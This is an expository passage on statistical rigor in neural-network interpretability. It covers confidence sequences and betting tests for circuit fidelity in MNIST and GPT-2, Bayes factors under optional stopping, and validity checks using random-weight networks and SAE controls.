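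The researcher then picks a threshold, such as a fidelity of 0.90, and keeps collecting data until the lower end of a confidence sequence passes it. Asiaee calls a claim that meets this standard "certified".

Asiaee computes the sequence in two ways. One is the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The other uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound from 1963, and gives an interval that extends this far on each side of the average after n runs:

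√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)], where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

Each δₙ is the share of the 5% error allowance assigned to sample size n, and the shares add up to 5%. The formula does not account for how much the scores vary, so the interval is equally wide whether the scores are nearly constant or jump between zero and one.

### Looking for failures without changing the question

A researcher who sees an explanation fail under one intervention will want to try similar interventions. A plain average of the results would then overstate the failure rate. Asiaee corrects for this with importance weights, a technique from survey sampling.

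Suppose the declared interventions are patches to ten heads, all equally likely. The explanation fails half the time for one head and never for the other nine, so the true failure rate is 5%. A researcher notices this and sends 30% of the runs to that head, drawing the other 70% from the declared distribution. The head then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, of the runs, and a plain average would give a failure rate of 18.5%.

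Each run is weighted by the declared probability of its intervention divided by the actual probability, which gives 0.1/0.37 = 0.27 for the troublesome head and 0.1/0.07 = 1.43 for each of the others. With these weights, the failure rate returns to 5% (0.37 × 0.5 × 0.27).

Drawing some of the runs from the declared distribution also limits the weights. If the researcher redirects a share α of the runs, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Without the runs from the declared distribution, a rarely tried intervention could have a very large weight, and a single failure could dominate the estimate. The researcher may use all earlier results to choose which interventions to try next but, as with the size of a bet, must choose before seeing the next score.

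Asiaee's proof allows the researcher to choose interventions this way, but prompts must still be independent draws from the declared distribution. Someone who writes new prompts to break a circuit would have to weight those too, but a handwritten prompt has no known probability.

### Simplified networks for reading digits

In the first experiment, Asiaee used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with more than 98% accuracy. Asiaee reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256, 128 or 64 in four ways: a structured form of pruning, merging units, deleting the units whose activations vary least, and deleting units at random.

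Each test used two images. Asiaee copied some units' activations from one image's run into the other's, choosing each unit with probability p, then did the same in the simplified network and checked whether both networks still predicted the same digit.

At p = 0.5, no simplified network came close to a fidelity of 0.90. At p = 0.1, several passed:

| Simplified network | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Runs to certify 0.90 at p = 0.1, betting | Same, Hoeffding |
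|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most variable units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merged to 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| 256 random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |
| Merged to 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 | 131 | 3,393 |
| Merged to 64 | 0.462 | 0.929 | 1,813 | over 10,000 |
| 128 most variable units | 0.493 | 0.917 | 4,725 | over 10,000 |

Whether a simplified network counts as faithful depends heavily on p. With 256 units, each test replaces about 26 of them at p = 0.1 and about 128 at p = 0.5. Neither is the correct value, and Asiaee recommends reporting results for several. The choice of score can also affect the result. In a separate comparison at p = 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee counted disagreements and 0.578 when the score measured the difference between the two networks' output probabilities, and the intervals did not overlap. At p = 0.2 or below, the choice of score made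 no detectable difference.

A random subset of 256 units passes the same certification threshold as the more careful methods, even though choosing units at random explains nothing about how the network recognizes digits. With 384 random units, fidelity reaches 0.988, compared with 0.989 for merging. The network has more units than it needs, so under mild interventions almost any large subset of them gives high fidelity.

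A more informative claim would be that an explanation beats a random one of the same size. Asiaee's method can also certify this by testing both explanations on the same images and swaps and computing an interval for the difference. At p = 0.5, merging to 256 units beat random pruning by 3.3 percentage points. The betting interval extends 1.6 points on either side of that difference and excludes zero, whereas the Hoeffding interval extends 6.7 points and includes zero.

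With structured pruning, fidelity was about 0.10 at every size below 512 units, roughly what guessing among ten digits would produce. Random deletion gave 0.988 with 384 units left. Asiaee doesn't explain the gap, but a mistake in the setup seems more likely than a pruning method so much worse than random deletion. A confidence sequence wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because it is valid for whatever the code computed.

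### Circuits in GPT-2 small

The second experiment used the IOI task. Asiaee patched the clean-run activations of circuits of 3 to 13 heads into the corrupted run and measured the clipped recovery of the logit difference on up to 2,000 prompts.

| Circuit | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90, betting | Same, Hoeffding | Prompts to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
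| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

The betting method needed almost the same number of prompts to certify 0.90 for every circuit, mainly because Asiaee capped the bets at one half. When betting against an average of 0.90, a perfect score multiplies wealth by at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.05. At that rate, wealth reaches 20 after 62 perfect scores, or 64 with the smaller bets at the start. The digit network also needed 64 runs when Asiaee removed no units. The 102 and 110 prompts are not far above the minimum of 64, and the 0.95 threshold separates the circuits much better.

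The smallest circuit consists of the three name-mover heads that copy "Mary" to the output. The largest circuit has ten more heads but recovers less than one percentage point more. Asiaee interprets this as diminishing returns. But the experiment includes no random sets of heads, so it doesn't show how much three arbitrary heads would recover, and the result for random pruning makes that comparison important.

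Clipping can also make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose a patch fully recovers the behavior on 95 of 100 prompts but scores −5 on the other five, where it pushes the model much further toward the wrong name than the corrupted prompt did. Clipping those five scores to 0 raises the average from 0.70 to 0.95. Asiaee argues that extreme scores often come from interventions that put the network into states it would never normally reach. This is sometimes true, but readers need to know how many scores were clipped, and the results don't report that.

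The guarantee also depends on what counts as an independent prompt. Researchers usually generate IOI prompts by inserting names, places and objects into a few templates. If they pick a template at random for each prompt, the prompts are independent draws from the declared distribution, and the certificate is valid, but only for those templates and word lists.

To support a claim about such sentences in general, the researcher has to sample templates and count each one once, as the repeat of the IOI analysis did with its eight templates. Under Asiaee's betting rule, even a perfect circuit would then need 64 templates to certify 0.90. Guo and colleagues suggest Asiaee's approach for interventions chosen during the experiment, but acknowledge that their own analysis would have to relax an independence assumption to handle clusters of templates.

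### Ten to thirty times cheaper than what?

Asiaee reports that betting cuts the cost of certification by a factor of 10 to 30. The comparison is with the Hoeffding confidence sequence, which is unusually wasteful. A researcher who is willing to fix the number of runs in advance could use an exact binomial test, the kind that counts wins and losses. For the digit network with no units removed, which never disagrees with itself, the methods compare as follows:

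| Method | Runs to certify 0.90 | Runs to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, valid at any time | 889 | 4,172 |
| Hoeffding, fixed number of runs | 185 | 738 |
| Betting, valid at any time | 64 | 125 |
| Exact binomial test, fixed number of runs | 29 | 59 |

So the ordinary test needs about half as many runs as betting here. The gap is smaller for networks that sometimes disagree. To certify 0.90 with about 80% power, a fixed test needs 46 runs for the network merged to 256 units, about 160 for the one with 256 random units and about 150 for the one merged to 128. Betting took 93, 249 and 131 runs, respectively. The freedom to stop at any time is worth the modest number of extra runs, but betting does not reduce the number of runs tenfold compared with ordinary statistics.

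The betting figures also vary a lot between repetitions. The network with the 128 most variable units took 4,725 runs in the main results, but the median over five repetitions was 1,217.

Asiaee tested the intervals by repeating one digit experiment 500 times, with up to 2,000 runs each. In the most demanding version, the program checked the interval after every ten runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The lowest share of betting intervals that contained the true value was 0.930 for intervals with a nominal level of 90% and 0.966 for those at 95%, so both exceeded their nominal levels. The Hoeffding intervals contained the true value every time, another sign that they are wider than necessary. One version used adaptive sampling to choose the interventions, but the images were independent draws in every version. The check therefore supports the mathematics but does not settle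 the question about templates.

### Chasing failures slowed certification

Looking for failures usually slowed certification. In one comparison, Asiaee certified a fidelity of at least 0.90 for the network with the 128 most variable units, whose true fidelity is about 0.92. This took a median of 1,217 runs with plain sampling, 1,708 when the sampler favored units with large outgoing weights, and 3,800 when it favored units involved in earlier disagreements.

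Part of the slowdown comes from the weights. The betting method needs scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee divides each weighted score by the largest possible weight. With α = 0.3, a disagreement rate of 10% becomes 7% on the new scale, and a run without disagreement multiplies wealth by 1.035 instead of 1.05. This rescaling alone raises the minimum from 64 runs to about 90, or to a little over 200 with α = 0.7. For the network with the 256 most variable units, Asiaee measured medians of 64 runs with plain sampling, 121 with α = 0.3 and 255 with α = 0.7.

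Asiaee tested whether adaptive sampling exposes a bad explanation faster than plain sampling, by trying to certify that the fidelity of the network merged to 256 units is below 0.70 at p = 0.5. Its fidelity there is about 0.55. Plain sampling was fastest, with a median of 88 runs, compared with 118 for the sampler that learned from failures and 201 for the one that followed the weights. Asiaee considers the sampler that learned from failures competitive because it won on three of the five random seeds.

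But that sampler updated its preferences only after every 100 runs, so a typical experiment ended soon after the first update and the sampler had almost no chance to use what it had learned. The comparison also measures the time needed to prove a bound on the average, whereas a researcher looking for counterexamples mostly wants to find a failure and examine it.

### Testing features one at a time

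Khera presented the feature test in a poster at an ICML 2026 workshop on hypothesis testing. The conference website has only an abstract, which leaves out the betting rule, the number of prompts and how Khera paired the ablations. The results can therefore support only limited conclusions.

For each candidate feature, Khera builds an e-process from paired ablations. The e-values for all the candidates then go into the e-BH procedure.

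On an artificial task where Khera knew which features mattered, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at a target rate of 5%. This is reassuring but weak evidence. If each run had a 25% chance of containing a false discovery, all ten runs would still be clean about 6% of the time. A very conservative procedure would also make few false discoveries, and Khera found that this one was more likely to miss features with smaller effects.

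Khera then tested 89 candidates from public SAEs for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, and the procedure selected six. With e-BH at the 5% level, each of the six must have an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. If a feature beats its control on 75% of prompts, a researcher who bets half their wealth on each prompt would need about 44 prompts on average to reach an e-value of 297, compared with 23 to reach 20.

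Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. This is less impressive if many of the 83 rejected candidates have interpretations that fit equally well, as they may if Khera chose the candidates because they are active on IOI prompts. e-BH also corrects only for the candidates that enter it, so if Khera chose the 89 using the same prompts, it does not account for that earlier search.

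On the same data, Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit, the method Enkhbayar used, selected nothing. This comparison is limited because the two methods test different things. Knockoffs test whether a feature carries extra information about a label, whereas Khera tests what happens when the feature is removed. Enkhbayar's selection formula also adds one to the count of features with large negative scores, so at a target of 5% it selects either at least 20 features or none. If Khera used the same formula at the same level, knockoffs could not have returned a list of six features, however good those features were.

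*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) shows that e-BH remains valid when a researcher stops a search over many features, if each feature's e-process is valid given the results so far for all the features and the researcher stops them all at the same moment. Suppose a researcher tests one feature on 200 prompts, sees which prompts it affects, and then decides where to bet heavily on a second feature using the same prompts. The first feature's results may predict the second's, so the bets are no longer fair. The researcher can avoid this problem by testing all the features on each prompt before moving to the next, and setting every bet on a prompt before testing any feature on it.

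### When other components compensate

A component can be important to a model even though removing it does little harm. For example, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name-mover heads of the IOI circuit from GPT-2 small, and the margin between the right and wrong names fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. Eight backup heads had taken over much of their function. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

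Restoring the three name-mover heads gave a recovery of 0.964 in Asiaee's experiment, whereas removing three such heads reduced the margin by about 11% in this one. Neither number is a statistical error, but a researcher who saw only one of them might think that these heads do almost everything or that they hardly matter, depending on which one it was.

The backups are even harder to detect, because a backup that is completely inactive while the main heads work has no effect when a researcher ablates it alone. The null hypothesis of a necessity test is then true, so the bettor's wealth is not expected to grow, however many prompts are tested. Gong and colleagues prove that information about single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish such a backup from a head that does nothing.

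To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance.

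*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for some apparent repairs. A later component may already oppose an earlier one in the normal model, and deleting the earlier one removes that opposition too. For example, if a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, deleting the head removes both contributions and the logit difference falls by only 1. The ablation again understates the head's contribution, although no other component replaced it.

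SAE features have a similar problem, because several features can carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studies the characters that language models play. In a preliminary check for that study, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior the researchers knew was tied to it. They decided instead to add and subtract feature directions and watch how the output changed.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives some idea of how often the choice of intervention matters. It tested 405 features, each active mostly before a particular word, in two small Pythia models. A feature passed the ablation test if removing it hurt predictions of that word significantly more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of equally active controls. Switching the feature on where it was normally silent produced the expected effect for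 65%, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. About 25% of the features therefore failed the ablation test but had the expected effect when switched on.

The ablation test detected 90% of the directions designed to affect the word in the smaller model. In the larger model, those directions often had the wrong effect, so nobody knows how many real effects the test missed there.

The result can also depend on which SAE the researcher uses. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to a single vocabulary item. This lowered the model's score for that item in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But with LlamaScope SAEs, the item returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96% to 98% of the time. Deleting features from two other SAE families, trained on the same base model, had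 more lasting effects. Cho and colleagues suspect that the way the SAEs were trained explains the difference.

Compensation usually hides effects instead of creating them, so it casts little doubt on Khera's six features but makes it hard to conclude that the other 83 do not matter. A researcher who suspects that a component is a backup could remove the main components in every run and then bet on whether ablating that component does more damage than ablating its control. The betting works as before, but the researcher has to decide which components to remove first, and each new combination counts as another test.

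## The view that stopping rules do not matter

Fixed plans, corrections and betting tests are all meant to limit how often a researcher rejects a true null hypothesis. Many Bayesian statisticians think this is the wrong goal. They want to know how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another, and they argue that the researcher's reason for stopping does not affect this.

### One result under three stopping rules

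The researcher who tested the repeated-name feature won on 22 of 30 prompts. If the feature's true win rate is p, any particular sequence of 22 wins and eight losses has probability p²²(1 − p)⁸. The stopping rule affects only how many such sequences are possible:

| Stopping rule | Chance of ending with 22 wins in 30 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Run exactly 30 prompts | 5,852,925 × p²²(1 − p)⁸ | 0.008 |
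| Stop at the eighth loss | 1,560,780 × p²²(1 − p)⁸ | 0.004 |
| Stop at 20 prompts with 15 or more wins, otherwise at 30 | 2,645,370 × p²²(1 − p)⁸ | 0.024 |

The largest p-value is six times the smallest, although the wins and losses are the same. But when we compare two possible win rates, the factor that depends on the stopping rule cancels out, so under all three rules the result is 27.5 times as probable with a win rate of 70% as with one of 50%.

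The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown p. According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the evidence an experiment provides about p. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) acknowledge that the principle rules out most standard measures of evidence, including significance levels and error probabilities.

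The stopping rule principle follows from it. Once we have the data, the rule that ended the experiment gives no further information about p, as long as the decision to stop depended only on those data. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage told psychologists in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation." *Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) quotes them in support of this view.

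The likelihood principle also has a well-known derivation, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1962. *Statistical Inference Lecture One* (Shaw, 2022) sets out a version with two assumptions. One is that two results carry the same evidence if they are equally probable whatever the value of p. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that is run matters. Both assumptions sound hard to reject, but Deborah Mayo disputes the proof.

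### Hidden intentions

In *Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity*, Berger and Berry (1988) complain that standard methods depend on the investigator's intentions, even intentions about data that nobody collected. Readers seldom learn of these intentions, which come from the person who produced the data rather than the people who have to judge it.

Mayo gives a partial answer in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), where QRPs are questionable research practices. On Mayo's account, the p-value accumulates over the looks up to the point where the trial stops. The researcher's p-value therefore covers the looks at 20 and 30 prompts, and is 0.024 whether or not they would have gone on to 40. But it still depends on what they would have done with 15 wins at the first look. If they would have continued to 30 anyway, the p-value is 0.008.

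Peter Armitage, who calculated the effect of repeated looks at the data, agreed that likelihood ratios and posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he saw this as a reason to distrust them. His remarks appear in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962).

With continuous measurements, a Bayesian who starts by treating every possible effect size as equally likely gets a 95% interval identical to the ordinary confidence interval. A researcher can therefore keep sampling until the interval excludes zero, even if the true effect is zero. Bayesians usually reply that anyone who thinks the effect might be exactly zero should give zero some probability of its own at the start.

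### A Bayes factor for 22 wins in 30

A Bayes factor does this by comparing two hypotheses directly. It is the probability of the data under the alternative, divided by their probability under the null. The null here is a win rate of exactly 50%. The alternative covers many win rates, so the researcher needs a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each one is before the data come in. With a uniform prior, which treats all win rates from 0 to 100% alike, the Bayes factor is

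2³⁰ × ∫ p²²(1 − p)⁸ dp = 2³⁰ / (31 × 5,852,925) = 5.9.

The data are thus about six times as probable under this alternative as under the null. This ratio is well below 27.5 because the uniform prior gives weight to many win rates that fit the data badly. Half of the prior's weight is on rates below 50%, where the feature does less damage than its control. Restricting the prior to rates above 50% raises the Bayes factor to 11.8.

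To reach a conclusion, the researcher multiplies the Bayes factor by the prior odds, meaning the odds they gave the alternative before seeing the data. If those odds were even, the alternative has an 86% probability after a Bayes factor of 5.9 and 92% after 11.8. A skeptic who started at 100 to 1 against would agree that a Bayes factor of 11.8 multiplies the odds by 11.8, but would still be at about 8 to 1 against.

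These Bayes factors are also e-values. The 11.8 is the wealth that the method of mixtures gave for the same 30 prompts. A Bayes factor is a test martingale whenever the null specifies a single distribution and the prior on the alternative is proper, meaning its probabilities add up to one. The prior then determines how to divide one unit of money among the bettors. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the bets are fair even if the prior doesn't describe anyone's beliefs.

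If the null leaves a parameter unspecified, the Bayes factor may not be an e-value. Suppose the researcher ablates the candidate on some prompts and the control on others, and records whether each ablation flips the model's answer. The null is now that both ablations flip the answer at the same unknown rate. With uniform priors on all the rates, one prompt of each kind gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 if the two results differ and 0.75 if they agree. If the true rate is 50%, these outcomes are equally likely and the average Bayes factor is 1.125, so the bettor makes money on average even though the null is true.

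Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) explain in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that such a Bayes factor is an e-value only for a null averaged over its prior. In the example, the Bayes factor averages exactly one if the unknown rate is drawn at random from 0 to 100%, but any given pair of features has one fixed rate. Comparing both features on the same prompt and counting wins avoids the problem, because the null is then a single number.

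### Rouder's simulations

The statement that a Bayes factor "handles" optional stopping can mean that the result does not depend on the stopping rule, that the odds remain accurate, or that the type I error rate stays under control. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes these three claims. The psychologist Rouder defends the second.

Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments in which the null was true and 20,000 in which the effect was 0.4 standard deviations. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the ratio of cases where one hypothesis was true to cases where the other was true about matched those odds. In another version, the simulated researchers stopped when p fell below 0.05. This raised the type I error rate to 11.5%, but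 the Bayesian odds were still accurate.

A sequence of results with a Bayes factor of 10 is, by definition, ten times as probable under the alternative as under the null. A researcher who sees that sequence stops whichever hypothesis is true, so the stopping rule does not change this ratio. If the two hypotheses were equally common to begin with, experiments that end with this sequence will come from the alternative ten times as often as from the null.

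Rouder also tried a case in which both hypotheses were wrong. The true effect was zero, but the hypotheses were that it was +0.2 or −0.2. Researchers who stopped as soon as the odds favored the positive effect by 10 to 1, or after 80 observations, got those odds twice as often as they got 10 to 1 odds for the negative effect. With unlimited data, they could always get 10 to 1 odds for the positive effect. Rouder blames the choice of hypotheses, since odds between two badly wrong models mean little. An interpretability researcher could make this mistake by testing only whether a feature raises or lowers the score for "Mary", without allowing for no effect.

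### Where default priors fail

These simulations drew the true effect from the same prior that the researcher used. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, object that few people believe their priors that literally, and that most use a mathematically convenient default. They repeated the simulations with a popular default test, but fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations instead of drawing it from the prior. The odds were only somewhat wrong when every experiment had ten observations, but when researchers could stop at 10 to 1, the odds from experiments that stopped early were much too high.

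The repeated-name example shows why. Suppose that features which matter typically beat their controls on 55% of prompts, but the researcher uses a uniform prior from 50% to 100% and stops at a Bayes factor of 20. Seven wins in a row give a Bayes factor of 32, but a feature with a 55% win rate is only 1.9 times as likely as a useless one to win seven in a row. The Bayes factor is too high because, under the prior, many features have win rates near 100%, which would make such a streak likely. When the researcher stops late, the Bayes factor can instead be too low. With 553 wins in 1,000, it is about 22, but a feature with a 55% win rate is about 270 times as likely as a useless one to produce that result.

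Some default priors also change with the design of the experiment. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for coin tosses, has one form if the number of tosses is fixed and another if it depends on the results, so someone who uses this prior cannot also say that the stopping rule is irrelevant. The prior's usual form makes a win rate within one percentage point of 0 or 100% ten times as probable as one within a point of 50%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet that it makes favorable, and most refused.

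The type I error guarantee for a point null still holds for any proper prior fixed in advance. De Heide and Grünwald do not dispute that optional stopping is harmless for someone who believes the prior. They object to telling researchers that Bayes factors allow free stopping without mentioning that condition. Their objection applies to a uniform prior on win rates, because hardly anyone thinks a feature is as likely to beat its control on 97% of prompts as on 57%. An interpretability researcher could do better by basing the prior on the win rates of features that earlier studies have tested thoroughly.

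### Evidence, validity and the decision to report

Polson and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to run together. The Bayes factor measures the evidence. Ville's inequality says how often a given threshold would produce a false rejection. Neither tells the researcher which threshold to use, because that depends on how plausible the hypothesis was and on the cost of each kind of mistake. They derive the cutoff

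Bayes factor ≥ (prior odds against the feature) × (cost of a false finding / cost of a missed one).

For a researcher who starts at 19 to 1 against and considers the two mistakes equally bad, the cutoff is 19, which happens to be close to the 20 that controls the type I error rate at 5%. If a false finding is five times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 95. The cutoff is only 1.9 for a shortlist of features to examine further, where a miss might be ten times as bad as a false lead. The repeated-name feature, at 11.8, passes only the shortlist cutoff, so it should be examined further before it is reported in a paper.

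These distinctions are easy to miss. Polson and colleagues say that Ville's inequality protects a likelihood ratio of 5.18 for 14 heads in 20 coin tosses. But they fitted the alternative (a 70% chance of heads) to those same tosses, which breaks the guarantee.

### A prior for every feature and a record of the search

Dropping the stopping rule from the analysis makes the prior more important, especially in a large search. In the earlier example of 20,000 useless features, the luckiest won on about 128 of 200 prompts. With the uniform prior on win rates above 50%, the Bayes factor in favor of a real effect is about 480. A reader who sees only this feature, with a plausible label, might start from even odds and end up 99.8% sure that it matters.

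A researcher who expected 20 of the 20,000 features to matter would start with odds of 999 to 1 against any given feature and end with a probability of about 32% that the best one matters. They need no separate correction for having picked the best feature, because the prior already accounts for how few features matter. If they had expected 200 features to matter, the same data would raise the probability to 83%. They should therefore state their prior before the search and report how many features the search covered, so that readers can substitute their own priors.

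The likelihood principle also does not justify leaving out data. Suppose the researcher ran three separate batches of 30 prompts and reported only the best, with 22 wins. If the reader treats this as an ordinary batch, the data favor a 70% win rate over 50% by 27.5 to 1. But the best of three batches has exactly 22 wins 18.7% of the time at a 70% win rate and 1.6% of the time at 50%, so the correct ratio is 11.6 to 1. The likelihood has to account for how the reported numbers reached the reader, including any selection. If the researcher reports all 90 prompts, the reader can use the full data and need not allow for the choice of batch.

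## The case that sampling error is the smaller problem

Bayesians, bettors and supporters of fixed plans disagree about how to weigh 22 wins in 30 prompts, but they all assume the measurement is valid. Some critics think invalid measurement is the usual reason interpretability findings are wrong. If an experiment measures something other than what the paper claims, precise error control helps little, because more data only reduces uncertainty about the wrong quantity.

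The case is stronger when data is easy to collect. The standard error of a win rate is about 9 percentage points with 30 prompts and 0.9 with 3,000, which a researcher can run on GPT-2 small in minutes. More prompts do not reduce other uncertainties this way. For example, patching suggests that the name-mover heads do almost everything, while ablation suggests that they hardly matter, and a million prompts would not settle which is right.

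### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested a great many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers are in a similar position, and demonstrates this on BERT, an older language model from Google. Its authors gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation at each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. They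 deliberately did not correct the p-values, and they do not expect these correlations to survive correction.

A simple classifier, called a probe, predicted sentiment better than chance from the activations of a network with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests might not remove this result, because it may be true. Random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it, so a review containing "terrible" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The probe can pick up that difference, but its success is not evidence of what a trained network has learned to compute.

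The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result would change with other prompts, another random seed or a proper correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind the researcher allows fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes it.

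Optional stopping belongs under estimation error because it distorts what a researcher infers about a quantity from a sample but doesn't change which quantity is being measured. Fixed plans, corrections and betting all address this kind of failure, which the paper regards as the part that standard statistics can already handle. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of the four kinds of failure.

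### Testing against random networks

To guard against dead salmons, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on copies of the network with randomized weights. If the researcher uses B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is 0.0099.

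The paper's appendix applies this test to three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks. In the first, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the random networks. In the third, probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the final layers did clearly better than the random networks.

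The location result shows how much a probe can find without trained layers. The network in this test had randomized layers but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to words before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations after all the random layers still explained about 38%. Someone who compared the trained network only with guessing would credit its layers with location information that was largely present in the embeddings.

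BERT may still represent sentiment even if it fails this test. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and the random networks were hard to beat because the words alone reveal so much about sentiment. Passing would show only that training changed the score, which could happen for an uninteresting reason such as larger weights. What the test measures also depends on which weights are randomized. Randomizing all of them tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add any information beyond the words themselves.

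### Interpretable features in untrained networks

The best-known result of this kind for SAEs comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the randomized versions kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of word embeddings, with new noise each time the same word appeared.

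Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE and measured how well each SAE reconstructed the activations. To score a feature, they had a large language model read the texts on which the feature was most active and write an explanation. The model then saw new examples with certain words marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The similarity was greatest in the larger models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that such scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones.

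However, Heap and colleagues found that the features differed in how many words they were active on. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. A feature for the word "John" is therefore easy to find in a random network and easy to explain. The repeated-name feature covers many names and depends on an earlier part of the sentence, so finding it would be more surprising.

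Heap and colleagues show that a high average explanation score is poor evidence that a feature reflects learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their result is less relevant to ablation, because a random network has no learned preference for "Mary" that an ablation could reduce.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, but kept some parts of the SAEs at or near their random starting values. In one version, the feature directions could move only a limited distance from where they began. This version nearly matched ordinary SAEs on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly beat them at editing facts the model states (0.73 against 0.72).

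"Near random" overstates how random the directions in that version were. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE had plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and the share of variance that another SAE design reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

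Random directions did well on one test. The researchers picked the single feature that best distinguished texts with some property, such as positive reviews, and trained a probe on it. The probe was 70% accurate with fixed random directions, the same as with an ordinary SAE. Among more than 70,000 random directions, a few will line up with almost any given concept by chance. The coincidence is in the directions rather than the choice of prompts, so testing the selected direction on new prompts would not expose it.

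Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce the activations well with mostly the wrong features, and a researcher who looked only at the reconstruction would not discover this by collecting more data from the same source.

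### Several explanations for one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a tiny example of a circuit that passes every ordinary check but is not the only answer. The network's input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so the output always equals X.

Suppose a researcher tests possible circuits by setting everything outside each one to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. A circuit containing only component A passes perfectly, as do one containing only component B and one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and nothing about the network favors either. A million runs would support all three circuits equally well.

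Different interventions can distinguish these circuits. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. We know which interventions to try here because we built the network. In a real network, backups may be active only in certain contexts, like the backup name-mover heads.

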